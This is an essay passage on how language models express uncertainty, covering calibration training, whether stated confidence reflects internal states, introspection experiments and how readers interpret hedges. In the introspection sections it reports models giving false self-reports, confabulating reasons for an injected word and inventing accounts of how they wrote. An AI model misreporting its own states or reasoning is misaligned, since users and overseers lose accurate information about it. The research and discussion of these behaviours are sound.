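Developers can reward stated confidence directly. Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly*, trained a model by reinforcement learning to give a confidence c with each answer. A right answer earned 2c − c² and a wrong one −c², which amounts to 1 point for being right minus the Brier penalty. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

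p(2c − c²) − (1 − p)c² = p² − (c − p)²

As with the Brier score alone, the model does best by stating a confidence c equal to p, the probability that its answer is right. Its average reward is then p², so it also gains from finding answers that are more likely to be right. When p is 0.8, stating 80 per cent earns 0.64 on average, while stating 95 per cent earns about 0.62.

Guo and colleagues' reward is equivalent to a weighted average of the model's scores under the threshold rule, taken over all thresholds t from 0 to 1. Each threshold has a weight of 2(1 − t), so high thresholds, where wrong answers lose the most points, count less. Suppose that the model answers whenever its stated confidence c is above the threshold. For a right answer, the average is the integral of 2(1 − t) from 0 to c, which is 2c − c². For a wrong answer, the factor 1 − t cancels and leaves the integral of −2t from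 0 to c, which is −c².

After training, the model's calibration error fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while its accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5 to 35.8 per cent. Errors made with a confidence above 0.7 fell from 88.6 to 3.9 per cent of all errors. Stating its average accuracy every time would have given the model a Brier score of 0.358 × 0.642, or 0.23. It scored 0.166, and lower scores are better, so it had learned to do more than that.

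Guo and colleagues also trained a model to insert an uncertainty marker while reasoning, so that another program could look up the missing fact before the model answered. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer earned −2 without the marker and 0 with it. Across six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38 to 59 per cent.

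Accuracy on those questions rose from 17.7 to 28.5 per cent after training, but better reasoning may explain little of the increase. Before training, only 59 per cent of responses included the final answer line needed for marking, and afterwards nearly all did. If responses without that line counted as wrong, accuracy among the responses that included it was about 30 per cent before training and about 29 per cent afterwards.

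It is harder to tell how far such training carries over to new kinds of question. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) describes RLCR, a training method whose reward is algebraically the same as Guo and colleagues'. RLCR improved calibration even on questions unlike those in training, but the calibration error on these questions was often still high, and models sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers.

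Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, found a likely reason why reinforcement learning can fail to calibrate a model's stated confidence. They first measured the confidence of Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B on mathematics problems. Each model gave a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5 per cent of its responses, and it favoured the same few high values even when it was wrong. Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model produces. By their analysis, it pushes the model towards or away from a particular figure in proportion to how often the model already states that figure. A model that almost never says 30 per cent therefore has little chance to learn that 30 per cent would have been right.

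Training Qwen3-8B with RLCR reduced its calibration error but did not improve its discrimination between correct and incorrect answers. The model had mostly shifted among a few frequently used confidence values until their average roughly matched its accuracy. The trained model's accuracy was 39.1 per cent lower on MinervaMath, a hard set of mathematics problems, than on the easier Math500, but its average confidence was only 9.7 per cent lower. A model trained this way can look well calibrated on problems of familiar difficulty and still be badly overconfident on harder ones.

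Wang and colleagues therefore first train the model on examples that cover the whole range of confidence. They collect 50 responses to each question and score each response 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The target confidence for a response is the average of its score and the share of the 50 that were right. If 40 are right, the target is 0.9 for the right responses and 0.4 for the wrong ones. The average target is still 0.8, so the model does not learn to be overconfident about the question as a whole. They then select equal numbers of responses at each level of confidence and train the model on these before starting reinforcement learning. They report that this improved both calibration and discrimination for five reinforcement-learning methods on 16 tests, some of which covered general reasoning rather than mathematics, while accuracy stayed similar.

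Cacioli's attempt to train Gemma 3 4B also shows why a model needs examples of low confidence. He had the model answer each training question ten times and set its target confidence by how many answers were right. His preregistered plan kept only questions whose most frequent answer was right. This removed most of the low-confidence examples, and discrimination fell from 0.55 to 0.51. When he departed from the plan and used all 2,000 questions, discrimination on new trivia questions rose to 0.77.

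After the training, the model almost always gave its confidence as either 5 or 95 per cent. It was right 22 per cent of the time when it gave 5 per cent and 77 per cent of the time when it gave 95, so its figures were still much too extreme, but a listener who knew this record could correct them. The training also lowered accuracy on trivia by 7.5 percentage points. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects not used in the training, discrimination rose only from 0.54 to 0.62.

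## Whether a model's stated uncertainty reports its internal state

A model can learn to state a percentage that matches how often it has been right, even if the percentage describes nothing inside it. Its words of uncertainty may not describe anything inside it either. When a chatbot writes "It seems to me that the main sugar in honey is fructose", "it seems to me" may be a hedge copied from people who write that way, in which case the sentence is about honey. But a reader can also take those words as describing the model, and then the sentence could be true even if the model is wrong about honey.

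The second reading does not require the model to have experiences. When people use "seems" epistemically, they imply that they are inclined to believe something, and researchers can measure something comparable in a model. Asked the same question repeatedly, it may answer "fructose" nearly every time, or only slightly more often than "glucose". Researchers can also examine its activations, the numbers it computes at each layer on the way to its next word, which may carry signs of how likely it is to be right.

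### Faithful and calibrated confidence

A model's stated confidence is faithful if it matches the model's internal uncertainty. Neither faithfulness nor calibration guarantees the other. Suppose four models answer 100 questions about food. We measure each model's internal confidence by how often it gives the same answer when asked a question repeatedly, and we assume that this rate is the same for every question.

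| Model | Internal confidence | Stated confidence | Answers that are right | Faithful? | Calibrated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 70% | 70% | Yes | Yes |
| B | 90% | 90% | 70% | Yes | No |
| C | 90% | 70% | 70% | No | Yes |
| D | 70% | 95% | 70% | No | No |

Model B has picked up popular misconceptions from its training text. It describes its own tendencies correctly, but it is wrong about food more often than its figure suggests. Model C has learned from graded examples that 70 per cent is a good figure to give for food questions. Its figure matches its error rate because it imitates those examples, and it would still state 70 per cent if it answered a question differently each time. Describing itself more accurately would help D, but B needs better information about food.

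Whether a statement of confidence is faithful also depends on which internal quantity one compares it with. In the earlier honey example, the model gave its exact answer a probability of 0.6 but gave the right sugar, counting all its names, a probability of 0.8. A stated confidence of 80 per cent would be faithful to the second figure but not the first.

### Where statement and state come apart

Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, had three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters attempt each question 50 times. They then fitted a weighted sum of each model's activations to predict how often the model would be right. In Qwen2.5-7B, the predictions had a correlation of 0.80 with the model's actual accuracy, although nobody had asked the model about its confidence.

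A second formula of the same kind predicted the confidence that the model stated when asked only to rate its chances. The weights in each formula define a direction in the space of possible activations. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. For these two directions, it was below 0.04 at every layer. When the researchers removed the ten directions that best predicted accuracy, they could still predict stated confidence almost as well as before.

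Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has the information it needs and fails to read it out, but their results don't quite show this. They used the correct answers to find the direction that predicts accuracy, and that direction may represent something like the difficulty of the question. Similarly, a doctor can often tell from a blood sample that a patient is ill, but that doesn't mean the patient had this information and failed to report it.

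They also compared the two directions when the model had to rate its confidence and solve the problem in one response. The cosine similarity, which had reached 0.26 when the model only rated its confidence, fell as low as −0.63. They call this "reasoning contamination". But the prompt they print asks for the rating before the solution, and they took the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. If the effect is real, it must come from the instruction to solve the problem.

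Their most direct evidence comes from steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to the activations while the model runs. Steering Llama-3.1-8B moved its average stated confidence on mathematics problems from 45 per cent down to 18 or up to 86. The model solved the problems in separate, unsteered runs, so its accuracy stayed the same. They then used the accuracy formula to decide how much to steer on each question. Calibration error fell from 0.15 to 0.04 for Llama, from 0.35 to 0.03 for Mistral and from 0.36 to 0.11 for Qwen. The steered confidence reflects the model's internal state, but only because the researchers measured that state and adjusted the output to match it.

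The form in which a model states its uncertainty also affects how often it overstates its certainty. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, gave Qwen3-4B short stories in which, for example, a pencil is in a red, white or blue box. The pencil *is* in the blue box if the story rules out red and white, but only *might* be there if the story rules out white alone. In stories of the second kind, the model wrongly expressed certainty 14 per cent of the time when it answered in a sentence and 27 per cent of the time when it could answer "I don't know". When it had to give a score from 1 to 5, it chose 5, for "certain", 80 per cent of the time.

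The scores may be a little less bad than they look. The instruction asks how confident the model is about the answer to a yes-or-no question, and a 5 could mean certainty that the answer is unknown. But Mazzaccara and colleagues also identified 20 features, or patterns of activity inside the model, that affected its wording much more than its scores. These features pushed it towards words like "might". Suppressing them made the model stop expressing uncertainty in stories where it had done so correctly. Strengthening them corrected 32 of 34 overconfident sentences and turned 30 of 82 overconfident answers into "I don't know", but corrected only 1 of 241 overconfident scores.

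In this small model, the use of "might" depends on an internal state that has very little effect on the score. But "It might be in the blue box" is still a statement about the pencil. The model can use "might" correctly without describing its activations, because they encode what the story leaves open.

Other studies find a closer connection between stated confidence and a model's internal state. Cacioli cites work by Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues, who found that models compute a confidence while answering, store it next to the answer, and retrieve it when asked. This stored information helped predict stated confidence even after controlling for token probabilities. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that stated confidence was poorly calibrated in four models, with errors of 0.16 to 0.27, but still helped predict when each model would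 decline to answer. Adjusting the stated figures to match past accuracy reduced the errors to between 0.005 and 0.032. Similarly, a bathroom scale that always reads five kilos too heavy still gives a reading that depends on the person's weight.

Training can strengthen the connection between a model's stated uncertainty and its internal state. Guo and colleagues trained a model to state calibrated confidence and found that training had mainly changed how the last layers turned existing internal information into a stated figure, and had not simply lowered every figure.

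### What would count as introspection

A model may describe its internal state accurately by coincidence. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, therefore propose calling a model's report about itself introspective if it accurately describes an internal state or mechanism and that state or mechanism helped cause the report.

The paper's first example fails the test. When asked for a poem about elephants and an account of how it wrote the poem, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro replied that it had jotted down phrases, pictured a family of elephants and read the poem aloud several times. The model cannot read anything aloud, and the whole account most likely comes from the way people describe writing poems.

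The second example concerns temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. When Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini 1.0 Pro to estimate its temperature, it usually answered that it did not have one. They then asked it to write a sentence about elephants and judge its temperature from that sentence. At a low temperature it wrote "Elephants are the largest land animals on Earth" and answered "LOW". At a high temperature it wrote of hordes stampeding "for love hidden in quivering scents" and answered "HIGH". They count this as introspection because the temperature affected the sentence and the sentence affected the answer. They offer it as an illustration and did not measure how often the model gets it right.

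However, anyone who read the sentence could have made the same guess. A man who notices that his handwriting is shaky may conclude that he has drunk too much coffee, but a colleague looking at the same page could conclude this too. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets a stricter standard that excludes such cases. A model shows introspective awareness only if its description of a state meets four conditions:

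1. The description is accurate.
2. It depends on the state, so that if the state had been different, the description would have been too.
3. This dependence does not run through words that the model has already written.
4. The model represents the state *as* a state of its own before or while it describes it.

Suppose researchers stimulate a model so that it tends to write the word "love", then ask what it is thinking about. It begins "I am thinking about", as almost any answer would, and the stimulation makes the next word "love". The answer is accurate and depends on the model's state, but it fails the fourth condition because the model did not register anything about itself before it wrote the word.

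Which of these standards to apply depends on what the model's report is for. Comșa and Shanahan suggest that a model could answer a question several times out of the user's sight, compare the answers, and report how far they agree. Its stated confidence would then be faithful, and a user who wanted a warning of likely mistakes would not care that the model got it by reading its own output. The stricter standard matters for deciding whether models know anything about themselves that an observer could not learn from their output.

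### Whether models know themselves better than others do

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested models' self-knowledge by having them predict their own behaviour. For example, the researchers might ask a model whether its reply to a question would be an odd or even number, or what the reply's second character would be. The model had to predict this without writing out any reasoning. The researchers then asked it the question separately and compared its reply with the prediction.

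Before training, the models predicted their own replies no better than someone who always guessed the most common kind of reply. Training GPT-4o on examples of its own behaviour raised its accuracy on new sets of questions from 32.6 to 49.4 per cent. The researchers then trained GPT-4o on the same number of examples of Llama 70B's behaviour. Llama 70B, trained on its own behaviour, still predicted its replies 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o did, although GPT-4o was generally the more capable model. This advantage did not extend to longer outputs such as stories, and the training did not help with related tasks.

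Llama 70B may have had the advantage only because GPT-4o is so different from it. A twin might use his own tastes to predict his brother's choices as well as his brother could. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (Song, Mahowald and Hu, 2025) therefore included pairs of models that differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training.

In one study, researchers gave 21 models pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. They recorded which sentence each model gave the higher probability, then asked the model which was better English. Both methods usually picked the grammatical sentence, but they agreed only weakly, scoring about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. A model's answers also matched the probabilities of a nearly identical model about as well as they matched its own. Neither this experiment nor a second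 one, on word prediction, gave evidence that models have special knowledge of themselves.

These results weaken the case for introspection in Binder and colleagues' experiment but do not refute it, because Song and colleagues did not train their models to predict themselves. Their grammar questions were also about English, and a model need not use its own probabilities to judge which of two sentences is better, just as a person can spell a word without thinking about how they usually spell it. Lindsey takes the two studies together to show that models predict themselves better than they predict other models, but not to show that they do so through awareness of their own processing.

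### Planting a thought

Lindsey, who works at Anthropic, tested whether models could report internal states that he had created. To get a pattern for a word such as "dust", he recorded a model's activations when it was asked to talk about dust and subtracted its average activations for other words. He then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it, added the pattern to its activations, and asked whether it detected an injected thought. A trial counted as a success only if the model reported an injected thought before mentioning the word, and then named the word or something close to it.

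Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 per cent of trials at the layer and strength of injection that worked best, so the figure probably overstates its ability somewhat. In 100 trials without an injection, the model never reported one, though with so few trials the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 3 per cent. Injecting the same patterns did not make it answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so the patterns were not just making it more agreeable. He also tested whether the model claimed a detection only as an excuse to talk about the word, by inviting it to name any concept it liked if it detected nothing. It still succeeded in 18 per cent of 50 trials.

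This is the best evidence that a model's description of itself is sometimes accurate because of the state it describes. It meets the first three of Lindsey's conditions, and he claims only indirect evidence for the fourth. He also warns that the rest of an answer may be wrong even when the detection is correct. If the answer adds that the thought of dust feels "artificially prominent", that detail may be made up.

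Later work looked for the part of a model's activity that such reports depend on. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares this part to the small share of brain activity that people can describe, such as an image that comes to mind, unlike the activity that adjusts their posture. The full study, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, estimates for each word the pattern of activations that makes a model more likely to write that word now or later, averaged over a thousand texts. A few of these word patterns could reproduce only 6 or 7 per cent of the variation in a typical concept's pattern.

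The researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of something, such as a sport, and then name it. Just before it answered, the pattern for "soccer" was strong. When they replaced it with the pattern for "rugby", the model answered "Rugby". When they made such swaps using only the small part of each concept's pattern that word patterns could account for, the new item became one of the model's five most likely answers in 59 per cent of trials. Swapping the much larger remainder had this result in 5 per cent. This smaller effect disappeared when they held the word patterns at their normal values, so the remainder had affected the answers only through those patterns.

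Patterns chosen for their effect on a model's words will unsurprisingly affect those words. The more interesting result is that the rest of a concept's pattern has almost no effect on what the model reports. Most of what happens in a model is therefore not self-intimating, because it can happen without the model being able to report it. Swapping the sports also does not meet Lindsey's fourth condition, because the pattern for "rugby" may have been only a plan to write that word.

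The study also repeated the test with planted thoughts, and the model named the planted concept in most trials. This rate cannot be compared with Lindsey's 20 per cent, because the researchers had written the start of the model's answer, in which it claims to have detected a thought. When they wrote this opening without planting anything, the model was most likely to say "elephant". Its report of a planted thought would then have been false. But the pattern for "elephant" had already been active while the model read the question, so the word did reflect something in the model.

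None of these experiments planted uncertainty in a model's activations. A model that can sometimes name the concept of dust when it is present there may still lack similar access to how likely it is to be right about honey.

### Whether such a report can be false

Lindsey's experiments produced several false reports. Some versions of Claude trained to avoid refusing requests reported injected thoughts when there were none. In one trial with the pattern for "ocean" injected, the answer was "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed."

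In another experiment, he put an out-of-place word, such as "bread", into a model's reply and asked whether it had meant to write that. The model normally called the word an accident. When he also injected the pattern for "bread" at an earlier point, the model often accepted the word as its own and made up a reason for it, much like the people who explained why they had chosen a photograph they had rejected. The model was wrong about where the word came from, though it may have been right that something like an intention to write "bread" was present.

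A defender of infallibility could answer that these are only false sentences, not false beliefs. To test this, researchers would have to find a belief about the model's own state in its activations, separate from the words it writes. If they found one, it would be a pattern of activity distinct from that state, and they could presumably produce it by steering the model when the state was absent. This is Armstrong's argument from distinct existences, and it is easier to apply to a model than to a person because researchers can already change a model's stated confidence without changing its accuracy. The defender could still reply, as Jackson does, that the belief and the state may be logically connected.

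A few statements a model makes about itself cannot be false. If it writes "I am now writing about honey", it is writing about honey. Similarly, "I put my confidence at 80 per cent" is true if it means only that the model is stating this figure. But in that sense, "I put my confidence at 95 per cent" would also be true when written by a model that gives the same answer only 70 per cent of the time when asked the same question repeatedly.

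## How a language model should word its uncertainty

To make a model's statements impossible to refute, a developer could train it to begin every answer with "It seems to me that". But the phrase would not help readers tell textbook facts from wild guesses, because it would introduce both. Sextus could call a whole book a record of how things appeared to him because nobody relied on it for practical instructions, as people may rely on a model's answers.

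Suppose that half of the model's answers have a 95 per cent chance of being true and the other half a 40 per cent chance. A reader gains 1 point by acting on a true answer and loses 3 by acting on a false one. With the same hedge on every answer, she can't tell which half an answer belongs to. Overall, 67.5 per cent of the answers are true, so acting on one earns her on average

0.675 × 1 − 0.325 × 3 = −0.30

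She does better to ignore the model, although half of its answers are very good.

If the model hedges only the weaker half of its answers, she can act on the other half and earn an average of 0.80 (0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 3) for each answer she acts on. That is 0.40 per question, even though the model's answers are no more accurate than before.

She might also look answers up. Suppose each lookup takes 0.5 points off her score and always gives her the right answer. If the model hedges every answer, she would look everything up and earn 0.50 points per question, the same as she would without the model. If it hedges only the weaker half, she can act on the other answers, look up the hedged ones, and earn 0.65.

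How reliable an answer must be depends on how much harm a mistake would do. The threshold rule for grading implies that this reader should act only on answers with more than a 75 per cent chance of being true. If she lost only 1 by a mistake, the threshold would be 50 per cent. A model often lacks information about what the reader stands to lose, so indicating how likely an answer is to be true usually helps her more than deciding for her whether it is good enough.

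### How readers take the words

A model can convey how likely an answer is only if readers understand its words as intended. In *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964), the American intelligence officer Sherman Kent recalled an official estimate that had called a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". He had meant a chance of about 65 per cent, but the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase gave him figures ranging from 20 to 80 per cent.

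Defining probability words does not ensure that readers interpret them as intended. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change defines "likely" as a probability of at least 66 per cent and "very likely" as at least 90 per cent. David Budescu and colleagues, in *The Interpretation of IPCC Probabilistic Statements around the World* (2014), asked people in 24 countries what probabilities sentences containing such terms conveyed. Their answers were closer to 50 per cent than the panel intended, but came nearer to the official meaning when the sentence gave the numerical range beside the phrase.

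In these studies, people gave numbers. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports whether people relied on an answer or looked the matter up themselves, depending on the words that introduced it.

| Opening words | Share who relied on the answer |
|---|---|
| "I'm not sure, maybe it's" | 4% |
| "I'm pretty sure it's" | 52% |
| "I'm fairly sure it's" | 68% |
| "I'm quite sure it's" | 92% |
| "I am certain it's" | 96% |

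The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests about 25 responses per phrase, so small differences mean little. But the gap between "pretty sure" and "quite sure" is 40 points, which few writers would expect. Chat models also often produced a phrase that makes people discard an answer. Their output contained "I'm not sure" 2,338 times and "I'm not entirely sure" 748 times. Ignoring an answer with a 40 per cent chance of being true is sensible for a reader who would lose 3 points for a mistake, but it wastes points in a pub quiz with no penalty for wrong answers.

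In *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (2024), Sunnie Kim and colleagues tested whether hedges make people less likely to accept wrong answers. They had 404 people answer medical questions, some with the help of a fictional search engine that gave answers written by a language model. When the answers contained first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but...", people trusted the system less, agreed with it less often and got more questions right, though they still accepted some wrong answers. Impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but..." had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. This does not show that first-person hedges work better, because two effects of similar size can fall on either side of the threshold for significance.

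Readers may also be more confident in an answer than the model's own confidence warrants. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Mark Steyvers and colleagues showed people models' answers with explanations and asked how likely each answer was to be right. People overestimated the models' accuracy when they read the models' usual explanations. Longer explanations made them more confident even when the answers were no more accurate.

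In a second set of experiments, the explanations expressed different degrees of confidence. When the wording matched the model's internal confidence, people's confidence was closer to the models' accuracy, and they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The evidence for this second improvement was strong in two of the three experiments, where the data fitted an improvement more than 100 times better than no improvement, and moderate in the third, where they fitted it 6.48 times better. But the researchers applied the matching rule to ratings they had already collected, so the results don't show how daily use of a matched model would affect people. They might learn its vocabulary and do better still, or they might stop noticing the hedges.

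### Choosing a wording

The best wording depends on what the model is unsure of and what the reader can do about it.

| Wording | Example | When it suits |
|---|---|---|
| Plain assertion | "Do not give honey to a baby under 12 months old." | The claim is well established |
| Verbal hedge | "Your honey has probably crystallised, not gone off." | A rough idea of the risk is enough |
| Number | "There is about an 80 per cent chance that this is heather honey." | Stakes differ between readers, and the model's figures have a good record |
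| Range | "Honey is usually 15 to 20 per cent water." | A quantity varies, or the model knows it only roughly |
| Naming the doubtful part | "You need 150 grams of honey. The baking time is smudged and could be 35 or 55 minutes." | Most of the answer is sound, and the reader can check the rest |
| Abstention | "I don't know who made this honey." | The model could only guess, or a mistake would do serious harm |

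A plain assertion is sometimes more careful than a hedged one. Honey can give babies botulism, and a parent who reads "It seems to me that babies should not have honey" might think that doctors disagree.

Numbers avoid the trouble Kent had with his colleagues, who took the same phrase to mean different odds, but they can look more precise than the model's record justifies. A small model that states 95 per cent confidence in nearly everything would mislead fewer people if it said "probably". If a model can only separate its answers into good and doubtful ones, two phrases are enough to express its confidence.

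When a model gives a range, widening it makes it less likely to be wrong but also less useful. "Honey is between 0 and 100 per cent water" cannot be wrong, but it is useless to a beekeeper. In *Graininess of Judgment under Uncertainty* (1995), Ilan Yaniv and Dean Foster asked people to compare estimates of the American government's spending on education, which was 22.5 billion dollars. Most preferred "18 to 20 billion" to "20 to 40 billion", although only the second range contains the true figure. Their preference is understandable, because the narrower estimate is only 2.5 billion out. But training a model on such preferences would teach it to give ranges that are too narrow.

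Naming the doubtful part of an answer tells the reader where to look. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues tested a version of this in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), with 30 programmers who used code suggested by a model. The programmers finished faster and made more targeted edits when the code they were most likely to need to change was highlighted. Highlighting the code to which the model had given the lowest probability was no better than highlighting nothing. A correct word can have a low probability because the model has split the probability among synonyms, so this kind of highlighting can send readers to check things that are not wrong.

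The model should also say why it is uncertain, if it can. Suppose someone asks how long to bake "the honey cake". If she has mentioned two honey cakes, the model should ask which one she means. If the model has no recipe for the cake, it should tell her that, so she can look elsewhere. "I'm not sure how long it takes" would be true in both cases, but it wouldn't tell her whether to clarify her question or look for the recipe elsewhere.

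### When to decline to answer

Abstention differs from even a very strong hedge because it withholds the answer. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) describes a project that shows how easy it is to confuse the two. To study how confidence is worded, the researchers had a model write 50 versions of the same answer, ten at each of five confidence levels, which people later annotated. The lowest level was a refusal to reply, but the instructions also required every version to convey the answer, which a refusal cannot do.

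When a model cannot distinguish its good answers from its bad ones, declining to answer withholds many correct answers from readers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives an example in which reducing a model's error rate from 25 to 5 per cent would mean discarding more than half of its correct answers. Published measurements of this ability, called discrimination, mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. Most leading models rarely decline, so they answer more questions but also make more false statements.

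Whether that price is too high depends on the reader. Suppose a model would answer 1,000 questions and get 750 right. It now gives only the 380 answers it is most confident of, of which 361 are right and 19 wrong. The error rate falls to 5 per cent, and the model withholds 389 right answers along with 231 wrong ones. A reader who gains 1 from each true answer then scores as follows:

| Loss from a false answer | Acting on all 1,000 | Acting on the 380 |
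|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 304 |
| 1 | 500 | 342 |

Withholding the doubtful answers helps the first reader but harms the second. If the model gave all its answers and marked 620 of them as doubtful, each reader could decide whether to use those. This is a strong argument for marking doubtful answers rather than withholding them, but it assumes that readers act on the marks, and Kim's participants only partly did so. Withholding an answer is therefore safer when a mistake would be serious for nearly every reader, as with a drug dose for a small child.

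Nobody can answer some questions, such as how much honey Shakespeare ate on his thirtieth birthday. Marking a figure as doubtful would not help, because the figure would still be worthless. Models often answer such questions anyway, and reasoning at length first can make them more likely to do so.

### What developers ask for

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. In a February 2025 version, "Express uncertainty" was only a guideline, the kind of rule that users and developers can most easily override, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*. The rule against lying was one level higher. That version also ranked five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

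The ranking does not by itself settle when to hedge. Suppose that we score the five outcomes 2, 1, 0, −1 and −4, and that an answer has a probability p of being right. Then the expected scores are

confident answer: 2p − 4(1 − p) = 6p − 4

hedged answer: p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

The model should then answer confidently if p is above 0.75, hedge if p is between 0.5 and 0.75, and give no answer if p is lower. But if a confident wrong answer scores −2, the expected score for a confident answer becomes 4p − 2, which is always twice the expected score for a hedged one. Hedging is never the best choice under these scores, even though the order of the outcomes has not changed. Developers therefore have to decide how *much* worse a confident error is, and the answer will be different for recipes and medicines.

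The October 2025 version of the Model Spec lists expressing uncertainty among the ways to reduce the harm from mistakes such as a wrong dose of medication (OpenAI, 2025). According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, an update in August 2026 clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. According to the announcement in Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes*, which does not mention hedging, the revision also dropped most of the detailed guidance on style.

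Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, treats hedging as a matter of honesty. Its *Claude's Constitution*, published in January 2026, asks the model to base its uncertainty on evidence and sound reasoning, even when this means disagreeing with official bodies. The model should also avoid conveying beliefs "with more or less confidence than it actually has". A model can meet one of these demands without the other, for example by faithfully reporting a level of confidence that is poorly calibrated to the evidence.

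The constitution also rejects "hedge-everything" help and lists needless caveats among a model's faults. It condemns "epistemic cowardice", which means giving deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy or placate people. It forbids using technically true statements to create false impressions. By that standard, a model would be deceptive if it told a parent "Some doctors advise against honey for babies" and left her thinking that other doctors recommend it.

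Neither document describes how models actually behave. Anthropic warns that Claude may fall short of the constitution, and in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) call the Spec a "north star" towards which OpenAI keeps adjusting its systems.

### Whether models should hedge more

The best reason for models to hedge more is that people already trust them too much. Readers in Steyvers's study overestimated the models' accuracy, and Kim's participants got more questions right when a model's answers contained hedges. Ordinary training may also remove useful hedges. *Relying on the Unreliable* reports that people whose preferences developers use to train models are biased against text that expresses uncertainty.

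One argument against hedging is that it lets the speaker evade responsibility. If a model attaches "but consult a professional" to everything, its developer can answer any complaint by pointing to those words, and the user doesn't learn which answers to check. Anthropic worries that a model trained always to recommend professional help, even when this does not serve the person, might come to care more about "covering myself" than about the person's needs.

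Hedges may also tire readers until they stop noticing them. Something similar happens to doctors whose computers warn them about possible problems with prescriptions. Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues reviewed the research in *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (2006) and found that doctors overrode between 49 and 96 per cent of these alerts. Many were irrelevant, so overriding them was often reasonable, but a doctor who dismisses alerts all day may also dismiss an important one.

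In March 2026 OpenAI said it had reduced unnecessary caveats and "overly declarative phrasing" in one of its models, and that the update reflected user feedback. This is evidence of what users like, but it does not show that they make better decisions without the caveats. Kim's participants did better with a system they trusted less.

Both arguments against hedging are strongest against hedges that don't vary with the question. The reader at the beginning was right to ignore the model that put the same caveat on every answer, but she would have a reason to read a hedge that appeared only on the doubtful half. The evidence therefore supports hedging more on answers that are likely to be wrong and less on the others, though a model that is poor at telling them apart will sometimes hedge the wrong ones.

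Hedging selectively also makes it harder for the developer to evade responsibility, because other people can check the hedges. If a model writes "probably" in 200 answers and only 90 of them are true, anyone who has kept a record can show that it misused the word. Nobody could use such a record to fault a model that writes "it seems to me" in every answer.
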